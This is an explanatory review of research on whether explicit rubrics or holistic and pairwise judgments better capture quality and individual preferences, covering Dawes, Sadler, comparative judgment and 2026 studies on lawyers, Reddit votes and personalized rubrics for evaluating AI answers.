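According to Dawes, people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining what they see. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had recorded did.

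Explicit criteria can also settle an argument. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to change to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on those criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet that was better than the standard one at stopping an attacker, less likely to cause serious injury and less dangerous to bystanders. The city adopted it. Because it was better on all three criteria, the choice between the two bullets didn't depend on the weights.

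### Outcomes in the world and a person's own wants

All of this research depends on an outcome that shows whether the expert or the formula was right. When a traveler chooses between two plans, there may be no such outcome. If wanting a plan means choosing it, the rubric has to predict the traveler's overall judgment, so it can match that judgment but can't be more accurate.

If wanting a plan means being satisfied with it later, the traveler's choice is itself a prediction, and a formula could predict better. Dawes gives a close example, in which he predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Among 42 couples, only 2 of the 30 happy ones argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy ones did. In a second group, of 27 people, the difference between the two rates had a correlation of 0.40 with their ratings of their own happiness.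 So two equally weighted items can help predict a very personal outcome. But the difference accounted for only 16% of the variation in the second group's ratings, and the study didn't compare the formula with the couples' own predictions.

Rubrics may also fail to meet the conditions under which simple formulas do well. A higher score on a criterion must always count in favor or always count against, whatever the other scores are, which is part of the independence condition for weighted sums. Dawes also notes that weights matter little only if the criteria don't tend to conflict. Central hotels usually cost more, so a traveler weighing location against price needs the right weights. The comparisons between experts and formulas also gave both the same recorded facts, whereas someone reading two essays can respond to things that nobody has recorded. Dawes accepts that the formula depends on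 people to decide what goes into it.

### The dispute over marking students' work

Education researchers have argued for decades about whether to mark essays by separate criteria or by overall judgment. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argues in detail against using fixed lists of criteria to grade open-ended university work. He rejects the comparison with Meehl's formulas because a criterion such as "coherence" is not a measured quantity, nobody can derive the right weights from evidence, and there is no independent outcome to check a mark against.

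According to Sadler, experienced teachers who grade with a checklist also form an impression of the whole essay as they read, and this impression sometimes disagrees with the total score. A teacher may find an essay brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every item, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them. Many teachers then adjust the item scores until the total matches their impression. Some can name the quality that the checklist left out, but they can't openly count it because they have told students that only the listed criteria matter.

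He thinks a longer list would not solve this. He once collected more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, which typically have 6 to 12 each, and could have found more. Dividing quality into more criteria also makes it harder to combine them into an overall judgment. Because criteria can interact, a formula for just six might have to account for 15 pairs and over 40 larger combinations. Some of what teachers value may also be tacit.

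Sadler suggests testing whether a list is sufficient by looking for excellent work that doesn't excel on every criterion, and for work that is strong on every criterion but not good overall. If anyone can find or write either kind, the list fails. This test is useful for finding gaps in a rubric, but it is very strict, because a few unusual essays could make a list fail even if it ranks most essays correctly.

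The evidence for Sadler's account is thin, because he developed it in conversations with other academics and doesn't report how often the problems occur. *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) found that several critics of rubrics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. A number of critics also had a narrow idea of what rubrics are for, often assuming that teachers use them only for final grades. Panadero and Jonsson want researchers to test the suspected limitations of rubrics rather than rely on anecdotes and assumptions.

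Sadler himself lists serious faults in overall marking. A mediocre essay gets a lower mark if the teacher has just read several excellent ones. What teachers know of a student's personality can influence their marks, and they may become more lenient or severe as they work through a pile. Sadler exempts tasks for which a few criteria define success completely, such as an engineering design that has to work, run efficiently and cope with difficult cases. His argument is therefore about essays, performances and other open-ended work, for which developers also tend to use rubrics.

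Defenders of rubrics point to reliability, meaning how consistently different markers score the same work. In 2007 Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scores more consistent, especially when they are specific to the topic and markers get examples or training. But rubrics alone did not ensure validity, meaning that scores measure what they are supposed to measure. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) also found that rubrics can lead markers to interpret students' work fairly similarly, and called for more rigorous research on validity.

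Scorers can agree on a total while disagreeing about its parts. Sadler observes that teachers often give an essay the same grade but very different scores on the criteria. Adding up the scores makes this more likely, because many combinations produce a middling total and few produce a very high or low one. Agreement between scorers is also a doubtful goal for a rubric that should represent one person. Two users with different tastes ought to disagree about which answer is better, and a rubric that made their scores agree would misrepresent at least one of them.

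### Ranking work by comparing it

Comparative judgment takes a different approach to consistency. Markers see two pieces of work and say which is better, without scoring either. The method goes back to the psychologist Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are better at comparing two things than at giving one of them a score. Pollitt promoted it for educational assessment in a 2012 paper. A statistical model usually turns the comparisons into a scale by giving each piece a strength θ, such that

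$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}}.$$

If essay A's strength is one unit above essay B's, markers should choose A about 73% of the time.

Studies of comparative judgment have reported high reliability, but some of the early figures were too favorable. Pollitt's adaptive version mostly paired essays that had done about equally well so far, and Bramley later showed with simulations that this inflates the usual measure of reliability. The method also takes many comparisons. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 assessments, Verhavert and colleagues estimated that each piece needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Teachers at a school can share that work, but a chatbot user who wants one good answer is unlikely to do it.

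Like a reward model's scores, the results don't include reasons. Markers may agree because they recognize the same good qualities, or because they all respond to something superficial such as length.

### A direct test with lawyers

Few studies have compared the two methods directly, because researchers need a standard of quality independent of both. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to create one by deliberately producing answers of different quality. They took 30 tasks from a private test owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks resemble work at large American law firms, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a client or revising a clause in the client's favor. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

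Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers. For each answer, its instructions asked for the same level of work ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate") on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. The model wrote 50 answers to each task at each level, so lawyers who did the same task usually read different answers.

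Fifty-one lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience took part. For each task, a lawyer saw three answers, one from each level, and either scored them all with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyer then used the other method for the next task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

Yang and colleagues combined all the lawyers' judgments for each task and used a rank correlation to measure how closely the resulting order of levels matched the intended one. The correlation is 1 for the intended order, 0.5 if two neighboring levels are swapped, and −1 for the reverse order. It averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The difference was much smaller for single judgments. Lawyers chose the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons, and that answer received the higher rubric score in 54.2% of pairs, counting a tie as half. The median time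 was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

The two measures differ so much because combining judgments removes much of the error. If 15 lawyers each pick the better answer two times in three, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right just over 90% of the time. More rubric scores help only if the rubric ranks the answers correctly on average. A company choosing between two models can collect many judgments, so 0.908 is relevant to it. Someone who wants an answer that suits them has only their own judgment, so the gap between 66.9% and 54.2% is more informative for them.

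Language models showed the same pattern when they did the judging. All eight that Yang and colleagues tested came closer to the intended order with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, chose the higher-level answer 89.0% of the time with comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics, slightly worse than guessing.

### Length, ties and the meaning of "excellent"

Length may explain much of this result. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, and an excellent answer was typically about twice as long as an intermediate one. Always picking the longer answer would have worked far better than the lawyers' judgments did. Claude Opus 4.8's 89.0% is also less impressive because model judges are biased toward length.

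To measure the effect of length, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers make another 300 comparisons. They kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to make it the longer of the two. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs, but after the change they preferred it in only 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues divided the original preference into an effect of length, *L*, and an effect of everything else, *Q*. They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answers as much as being shorter now hurt them:

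$$50+Q+L=70.3,\qquad 50+Q-L=43.7.$$

This gives 13.3 percentage points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so about 66% of the advantage above chance was associated with length. With answers of equal length, lawyers would pick the excellent one about 57% of the time. The share of the advantage not associated with length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. The 66% may not all be bias, since a longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten answers may have improved in other ways as they grew. Nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so it's unclear how much length helped the rubrics.

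The rubrics did poorly mainly because they seldom distinguished between the answers. Two answers got the same number of points in about three-quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion. When the scores differed, the better answer won only slightly more often. An excellent answer beat an intermediate one on 14.1% of criterion comparisons and lost on 10.5%. The items that Yang and colleagues examined were mostly about completeness, one of the six qualities they had varied. If all three answers mention the relevant clause, an item that checks for it can't show which answer analyzes it best.

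Penalties caused a further problem when a model, GPT-5.4, did the scoring. Excellent answers earned an average of 10.3 points and lost 3.0, while intermediate ones earned 9.4 and lost 1.9, so the excellent answers finished slightly lower, at 7.3 against 7.5. Removing the penalties raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 scored excellent answers above intermediate ones from 37% to 83%, but made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

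The study tried only one rubric per task, and some were very short, including one with two items and another with three. The results are therefore stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general. Better rubrics might narrow the gap, particularly if they covered depth or nuance as well as content. The researchers have released the answers and judgments, so others can test this.

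Yang and colleagues' figures give little support to their suggestion that experienced lawyers may recognize qualities they can't easily list. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher-level answer in only 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years did so in 74.3%. The advantage of comparisons over rubrics was also smallest in the most experienced group, at 5 percentage points. These lawyers may have noticed faults in the longer answers, or wanted something other than what was described as excellent in the instructions.

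The second possibility matters most for individual wants, because the standard in this experiment came from a prompt, and a lawyer who preferred a short, plain memo counted as wrong. In the researchers' advance check of the levels, even GPT-5.4 preferred excellent answers to good ones only 69 times out of 100. Since no lawyer used both methods on the same task, the data can't show whether a rubric picks the answer that the same lawyer would choose without one. They also can't show how lawyers would have done with rubrics they wrote themselves.

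### When the preferred qualities are on the list

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), a small Korean study, analyzes scores from a rubric that does include qualities such as creativity. It covers 30 argumentative essays, six by school students and six by each of four language models that are now out of date. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored every essay on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' 53.44.

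Two formal criteria, spelling and an appropriately formal style, accounted for 8.19 points of the gap, or 44.7%. The models' essays received the maximum score for spelling in every rating. The students' essays had the highest average for creative content and for natural Korean phrasing, and they tied with one model's essays for creative expression. They led by 4.99 points on these three criteria together but trailed by 23.34 on the other 13. Someone would have to give the three criteria nearly five times their weight for the students' essays to match the overall score of the models' essays.

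For a reader who cares mainly about an original voice, the published total might well favor the wrong essays, even though the list included what they wanted. The raters were not asked which essays they preferred overall, so nobody knows whether the total misrepresents their preferences. The weights also reflect the rubric designers' choices. The rubric gave expression 50 of its 100 points, while the official Korean framework it partly drew on gives expression 10 of 45.

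The study included only six student essays and three raters from similar backgrounds, so the averages could easily change in a larger one. The raters had also helped design the rubric after learning who had written an earlier set of essays, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it. Their ideas about how models write may have influenced the scores, including those for creativity.

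The raters agreed fairly well on the total, at 0.605 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For creativity and natural phrasing, agreement was only between 0.09 and 0.19, and the raters ranked the five sources differently. This fits Sadler's observation that people can agree on a grade without agreeing on its parts. The raters may have had different tastes or understood the criteria differently, and three people are too few to tell which. If they had different tastes, averaging their scores would hide the individual preferences that a personal rubric is supposed to capture.

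## Large records of real choices and how much criteria explain

The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment may have done badly with rubrics only because the rubrics were poor. A fairer test takes choices people have already made and searches for the written criteria that best predict them. Researchers also train a model directly on the same texts and choices, without requiring it to state reasons. If the trained model predicts new choices better than the best criteria do, researchers call the difference the articulability gap.

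Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, ran the largest test of this kind. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from code, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humor. The judgments are real decisions, such as a conference accepting a paper or a reader upvoting a story, rather than answers given to a researcher. More than 90% of them are reactions to news tweets and upvotes on jokes, so the total is a poor guide to how much data the other fields have. The researchers defined 42 prediction tasks and could make the full comparison on 28.

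### Programs, criteria and a trained model

A program can check some qualities of a text, such as whether a code change makes a test fail. Others can be put into words but need a reader to judge them. For stories, these written criteria included "micro-tension keeps pages turning" and "no stumbles read aloud", and a judge scored each story on each one. Spangher and colleagues measured how well the programs alone predicted people's choices, then how well the programs and written criteria predicted them together. Finally, they trained a language model on the texts, the criteria scores and the outcomes, without restricting which features it could use.

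To score a predictor, they take one text that people preferred and one that they didn't, and count how often it rates the preferred text higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For upvotes on Reddit stories, programs reached 0.609, programs and criteria together 0.665, and the trained model 0.792. The share of predictable preference within reach of words is therefore

$$\frac{0.665-0.5}{0.792-0.5}=57\%,$$

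and the other 43% is the articulability gap. The table gives the same calculation for ten tasks.

| Field | What is predicted | Programs | With criteria | Trained model | Share within reach of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Which answer wins a reward on Stack Overflow | 0.739 | 0.787 | 0.811 | 92% |
| Code | Which changes GitHub projects accept | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Mathematics | Votes for answers on Math Stack Exchange | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
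| Law and policy | Which public comments an agency responds to | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Journalism | Which BBC articles are most read | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Journalism | Engagement with news tweets | 0.542 | 0.600 | 0.646 | 68% |
| Humor | Upvotes for jokes on Reddit | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Academia | Citations of machine-learning papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
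| Fiction | Upvotes for stories on Reddit | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Fiction | An editor's yearly top 50 very short stories | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | 100% |

Spangher and colleagues estimate that words can capture at least 85% of preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks vary more. Words capture only 68% for news tweets, but they capture everything the trained model could predict about the editor's list of short stories, although nothing predicted that list well. The 72% figure for code changes is provisional because the researchers used a non-standard model.

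Humor falls in the lower group, but the researchers also call it highly articulable. Both descriptions fit because its median task is at 85%, on the border. They had expected humor to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but it was hard mainly for programs, which captured a median of only 30%, whereas a judge could recognize things like misdirection.

Criteria best explained the choices of editors and juries who pick a few winners, and were worst at explaining those of crowds. For machine-learning papers, criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference for conference highlights, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. The gap between what criteria captured and what was predictable tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision, with a correlation of 0.46 over the 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues connect this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that groups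 share norms that change too often to write down.

### How many criteria the search missed

The researchers used four published methods of finding criteria, because a gap might only mean that they hadn't searched hard enough. In one method, they show a language model some texts with their outcomes, ask it for criteria that would predict those outcomes, and then show it the cases the criteria predicted wrongly. For stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and by then the score had almost stopped rising.

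To estimate what a longer search would add, they borrowed capture-recapture from ecology. An ecologist marks the fish in one catch, returns them to the lake and counts how many fish in the next catch already have a mark. If most do, there can't be many others. In the same way, if a new round of searching mostly proposes criteria that earlier rounds had found, few remain. Suppose 20 of the last 100 proposals are new. The estimate is then that the search has yet to find 20% of what it would propose. If the criteria found so far have raised the score by 0.04, the rest should add at most

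$$0.04\times\frac{0.20}{0.80}=0.01.$$

This assumes that the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. For stories, 37% of the last round's proposals were new and the search had added 0.015, so the missing criteria would add an estimated 0.009. That would bring the criteria to 0.674, still far below 0.792.

The estimate is less reliable than it looks. Spangher and colleagues checked it by cutting their searches short and comparing the predicted limit with what later rounds added. The limit held at 18 of 30 stopping points, mostly the later ones. They report all 30 in a footnote, but the detailed results don't support that. Running other criterion-finding methods separately on the same tasks was a better check. For stories, these methods added 0.038, about four times the predicted maximum.

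On 13 tasks, the gap averaged 38% of predictable preference with the researchers' own criteria. Adding everyone else's criteria and the allowance for undiscovered ones reduced the average to 21% and eliminated the gap for the BBC's most-read articles. So close to half of the original gap came from criteria that someone could state, or that the researchers allowed that someone might. No domain expert wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might well have thought of some that the software missed.

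Better judges seem to matter less. Combining the scores of seven judges raised the result by at most 0.005 on the two tasks where the researchers tried it. Rewriting the instructions for each judge raised it by up to 0.05, but only for paper acceptance. However, all the judges were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the stronger ones generally did better.

### Cues that nobody values

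The trained model may also have an unfair advantage, because it uses anything that predicts the outcome, including things no reader cares about, which makes the gap look larger. The researchers checked for these misleading cues in several ways. They scrambled the words of each text, since a criterion that still predicts the outcome must be picking up vocabulary or length rather than the quality it names. They also checked whether a cue still worked among texts of similar length or age, and used a language model to classify whether it measured the work itself or its circumstances. To test these checks, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones, and the checks detected it.

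Spangher and colleagues deleted each cue they found, compared only texts that shared it, or subtracted its effect statistically. For stories, subtracting 70 cues, such as short paragraphs and the number of quotation marks, lowered the trained model's score from 0.792 to 0.737. That is still above the criteria's 0.665, but by this measure the criteria would capture 70% of the preference instead of 57%. After the subtraction, the trained model still beat the criteria on only three of 13 tasks. Spangher and colleagues consider this test too harsh, because a longer story may also be better, in which case subtracting length removes real quality. Their headline percentages use the scores from before the subtraction.

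Reddit votes also depend heavily on timing, since people who arrive early see fewer competing stories. Posting time and position alone predicted a story's upvotes with a score of 0.829, better than the model that used the story's text. Comparing only stories from similar positions in the thread shrank the gap by about 30%. Exposure therefore explains much, but not all, of what looks like unexplained taste in these records.

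### Whether the rest is beyond words

Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the remaining gap, but they don't claim that it is tacit knowledge. One of their experiments suggests that much of it can be put into words. They had a model describe each story in about 60 words without knowing how many votes it had received, then trained a new model on the descriptions alone. With all the training data, this model scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the full stories. The model trained on descriptions therefore kept 77% of the full-story model's advantage over the criteria.

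But the new model still had to learn from readers' votes which parts of a description mattered. Someone can describe a story's events and tone without having a general list that predicts whether readers will like it. The problem therefore seems to lie more in fixed lists, whose items have to apply to every story, than in language.

Answers on Math Stack Exchange show how a fixed criterion can fail. Complete derivations scored higher on the criteria, but voters sometimes preferred a hint that left the rest to the person asking. Hints made up 60% of the popular answers that scored too low, compared with 20% of similar answers that were scored correctly. Adding the criterion "gives a hint" would hardly help, because many unpopular answers are hints too. The researchers wrote dozens of new criteria from such cases and added them to the lists, but the gap narrowed on just six of 15 tasks, never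 by more than 0.025, and widened on most of the others.

Two people also read texts that the trained model had rated much better than the criteria had. They often noted clear writing, a twist or novelty. Any judge that reads one text at a time will have trouble assessing novelty, because it depends on what others have written. For citations, the researchers supplemented the criteria with information about how often similar papers had been cited. This closed 46% of the gap without adding any criteria, but it did little or nothing for stories and jokes.

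### What happens when criteria do the choosing

A gap in prediction matters more if it changes which text ranks first. In cases where people had chosen among several texts, such as the answers to one question, the researchers compared the text the criteria ranked highest with the one the trained model ranked highest. The trained model's top text matched people's choice more often on 13 of 16 tasks. When the two disagreed about which paper would be highly cited, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. For accepted answers to mathematics questions, the ratio was only 1.4.

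For each writing prompt, they then generated 18 stories with three language models and six sets of instructions, and had both predictors rank these together with the stories people had written. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria favored a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, which scored well on every item about escalation and payoff. The trained model favored a first-person account with no dialogue and a distinctive voice.

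Across tasks, the trained model's top choice averaged about the 70th percentile when ranked by the criteria, while the criteria's top choice averaged only about the 60th percentile when ranked by the trained model. Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting for stated criteria loses unstated preferences, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would predict. The result only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. Nobody asked people which of these stories they preferred, so the trained model's top choice may not have been better. The trained model also had the criteria scores among its inputs, so its top choice could be expected to rank higher by the criteria than the criteria's top choice ranked by the model. And choosing the best of about twenty stories is mild optimization. The researchers left the harder test of training a model on the criteria and seeing what it loses for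 later work.

### Shared taste and personal taste

None of these percentages measures how much of one person's preference a rubric can capture. Spangher and colleagues divide each outcome into four parts: what programs can check, what words can express, the gap, and a remainder that contains both noise and personal preference. If half of readers love twist endings and half hate them, their votes cancel out, and neither the criteria nor the trained model can capture either preference. A personal rubric would work well for a reader whose taste is unusual but easy to state, even in a field with a large gap.

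Pooling can also make criteria look worse than they are. When the researchers predicted which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit communities, the criteria scored 0.606 with one set of weights for all four. With weights fitted to the books community alone, they scored 0.837 there. The communities evidently applied different standards, and pooling made some of that disagreement look like preference that can't be put into words. However, moderators enforce posted rules, so their decisions should be easier to describe than a reader's taste. Separate weights for subfields didn't help on eight other tasks, perhaps because each subfield had too little data.

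Two tasks came closer to measuring what individuals want. On both Stack Overflow and Math Stack Exchange, a user can offer reputation points for the best answer to a question. Adding the identity of the user who offered the points to the criteria-based predictor closed only 2% of the gap on Stack Overflow and 5% on Math Stack Exchange. Among Math Stack Exchange users who had made at least five such offers, it closed 23%. Personal taste may therefore account for a fair amount of the gap when there are enough choices from each person to learn it.

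### Short lists drawn from pooled choices

Banks of more than a hundred criteria are good for measuring a gap but awkward to use. Several methods try to compress people's choices into a short list that a developer can read and apply to any prompt. Inverse Constitutional AI, one of the best known, infers a few principles that would explain people's preferences between pairs of answers. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, compared it with four other methods and their own.

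Their method has a model name 5 to 15 differences between the answers in each of 1,000 pairs, then merges duplicates until about 20 criteria remain. On one dataset, it started with 3,151 candidates. The first version kept criteria that often distinguished the two answers, but some of these, such as length, were poor predictors of which answer people preferred. Judges using such lists agreed with people's choices 65.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Keeping only the criteria that usually favored the preferred answer raised this to 68.6%. The best of the other methods, Auto-Rubric, reached 68.7%, so Inverse Constitutional AI did no better than that in this comparison.

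A short shared list therefore gets almost a third of the choices wrong. Some of these errors presumably come from disagreements between the people choosing, which no shared list could predict. Roy and colleagues also found that a list that predicts ordinary choices well isn't necessarily hard to exploit, which matters when a model is trained on it.

People can share a list of criteria but weigh them differently. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model give reasons for choosing either option in many pairs of films or moral dilemmas, then condense the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth or humor. About 900 people each made 20 choices, and the method estimated how much each dimension mattered to each person. It predicted their other choices better than a model restricted to ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for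 dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

A harder test than random dimensions compared the named dimensions with the ten along which the options differed most, whether or not anyone could name those ten. The named dimensions did at least as well. Because every version had only ten dimensions, the experiment doesn't show how much a model that could use everything in the text would have gained. The named dimensions covered 14% to 17% of the measured differences between dilemmas, films or wines, but only 6% of those between chatbot answers. These percentages don't measure how much of people's preferences the dimensions capture, because many differences matter to nobody. The lower figure for chatbot answers does suggest that they are harder to sum up in a few named qualities than films are.

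Wojtowicz and colleagues also let some participants correct the model's inferences about them. After each choice, the model showed statements about what the participant seemed to like, and the participant could keep or remove each one. The corrections improved prediction by another 4.5 points for dilemmas. They didn't improve prediction for films, but people still clearly preferred the corrected profile. People can apparently prefer a description of themselves that predicts their choices no better, so a user's approval of a rubric is weak evidence that it will pick the answers they want.

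## Studies of individual users and their own criteria

Choices pooled across people can't show whether a checklist suits the person it is meant for. Researchers have to watch individuals write criteria, or infer a person's criteria from their past behavior and test those criteria against what that person does next. Several recent studies do one or the other, but most are small, and in many of them a model makes the final judgment of an answer in place of the person.

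### Criteria that change as people read

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched people write criteria with EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built for developers. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. A model then turns each criterion into several possible checks, either short programs or instructions for a judge. Meanwhile, the user marks some answers as good or bad, and for each criterion EvalGen keeps the check that best agrees with those marks.

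Nine practitioners who had built on language models each tried the tool for up to 40 minutes. Most of them checked the output of an older OpenAI model. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe each one in a sentence and leave out hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and had to decide whether that broke the rule about hashtags. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and concluded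 that people can't fully settle their criteria before they judge answers.

Criteria can drift for several reasons, which have different implications for checklists. The hashtag question looks like a preference that was unstated or formed on the spot, and it would fit on a list once someone had raised it. The proper-noun rule is more ambiguous, because the two participants may have found a more sensible standard or lowered theirs to suit what the model could do. The study doesn't show which happened, because it didn't measure whether the later criteria served anyone better. The participants also had no personal use for the tweet summaries. Their criteria might have settled with more time, though Shankar and colleagues doubt it because the criteria depended on the answers people happened to see.

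Participants rated whether the final checks agreed with their marks, giving scores from 1 to 6 on a 7-point scale, with a median of 4. One problem was that participants meant different things by the same words. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. Both got the same program, which checked for the hashtag character and so suited only the second. The marks were also an imperfect standard, since one participant twice marked an answer as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

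Letting a person choose the criteria helped in a separate test, where two of the researchers marked 100 model-written product descriptions as good or bad. EvalGen, using criteria a person had chosen, caught 73% of the bad descriptions with four checks, while a fully automatic system caught 49% with nine. Both also rejected 39% of the good descriptions, so even the better list was a poor substitute for reading them. In a second test, on summaries of medical calls, both systems caught only 33% of the bad summaries, though EvalGen used fewer checks.

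*RubricBench* (2026) compares human-written and model-written rubrics more broadly, on pairs of answers chosen to be hard to judge. Judges picked the better answer considerably more often with the human-written rubrics. But experts wrote those rubrics from each task's instructions, not from knowledge of a particular user. The result therefore shows that people are better than models at working out what a task requires, which is only part of what an individual wants.

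*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool designed for criteria that drift. Users write a rubric with several levels for each criterion instead of yes-no items. The tool scores a draft, explains why it chose one level over another and suggests edits. It also reviews the user's rubric against a "rubric of rubrics", based on research into what makes a rubric good. Users can revise their rubric at any time.

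In one experiment 48 people revised a piece of writing, and in another 36 people created rubrics. iRULER led to higher quality scores than either a rubric that people could only read or ordinary written feedback from a model. Participants also found it more helpful and closer to their own judgment. A model gave the quality scores, but Bai and colleagues checked its scoring against two human experts and found good agreement. However, a rubric can meet every standard for clear criteria and well-spaced levels without including what its author cares about most, and only six people went through the whole cycle of writing a rubric, using it on a text of their own choice and refining it. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that help improves people's rubrics than that the improved rubrics capture what those people want.

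### Questions, examples and instructions

People who struggle to write criteria may still be able to answer questions or provide examples. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a model interview people about matters such as which articles they would like to read. The interviews were often more informative about a person's preferences than instructions the person had written or examples they had labeled. Participants said the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they had not anticipated. A question may remind someone of a preference or create one, as may the master lists that Bond and colleagues gave their students.

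DITTO (Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) is a method that uses examples instead of stated criteria. It takes fewer than ten samples of what a user wants, usually their own writing, and trains a model to prefer these to its own drafts. In a small user study, people preferred the results to text a model produced from instructions they had written and refined themselves. Style may be easier to show than to describe. The models in both studies are long out of date, and newer ones probably follow written instructions better.

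Later work tries to derive written criteria from examples. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki et al., 2026) starts from comments that reviewers have left in the margins of drafts. A model reads the comments and writes a rubric describing when a reviewer would object, to what and in how much detail. The model then uses the rubric to predict the comments on particular passages and records which criteria it relied on. A judge compares each prediction with the real comment, and the model revises the criteria that led to wrong predictions.

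The judge scored predictions for new drafts from 0 to 10. Across nine tasks, the average was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first version and 4.93 after revision. Most of the gain came from the seven tasks in which a model had written the comments to match an existing rubric. The average for those tasks rose from 2.2 to 4.6, while the average for the two tasks with human comments, on research proposals and student essays, rose only from 5.5 to 6.1. A rubric is easier to recover from comments that were written to match one. The method also pools the comments for each task, so it captures what reviewers have in common rather than how they differ.

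In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much a person's own statements help a judge predict their choices. They used part of PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots and their preferences among the answers. The judge was o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. Guessing would be right half the time.

| What the judge knew about the user | Choices predicted correctly |
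|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.4% |
| The user's description of themselves | 63.2% |
| Age, job, education and similar facts | 63.3% |
| The user's weights for general qualities | 63.6% |
| A profile that the judge inferred for itself | 64.0% |
| The user's instructions on how an AI system should answer | 64.2% |
| The weights, profile and instructions together | 66.2% |

The weights are the closest thing here to a personal rubric, and they added only 1.2 points. One user gave helpfulness 100, fluency and factuality 98 each, values 61, safety 29, diversity 20 and creativity 9. Weights like these are little help in predicting which of two fluent, factual answers a user will choose. More specific criteria might have helped more, but PRISM offered everyone much the same list of qualities. The differences between single rows are also too small to rank the kinds of information confidently. The combination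 did best, which suggests that what people say and what a model can infer about them are partly separate sources of information.

### Rubrics learned from one person's history

If people can't say much that helps, a model can try to write the rubric from what they have already done. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, do this with a person's past writing, such as the reviews someone has posted on Amazon. A model reads some of the texts and proposes yes-no criteria, each about a single feature of style, structure or content. A filter then tests every criterion against every one of those texts. If *m* is 1 when text *i* meets criterion *j* and 0 when it doesn't, the filter keeps the criterion only if

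$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_{ij}\ \ge\ \tau .$$

With τ at 1, the strict setting that Qiu and colleagues suggest, a criterion has to hold in every text. This removes incidental details, such as a remark about shipping in one review, but also anything a person does only in certain circumstances. Someone who jokes in reviews of bad films but never of good ones would lose the criterion about jokes, unless the model had written the condition into it. A recently acquired taste would also be lost, because the older texts don't show it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats preferences as fixed.

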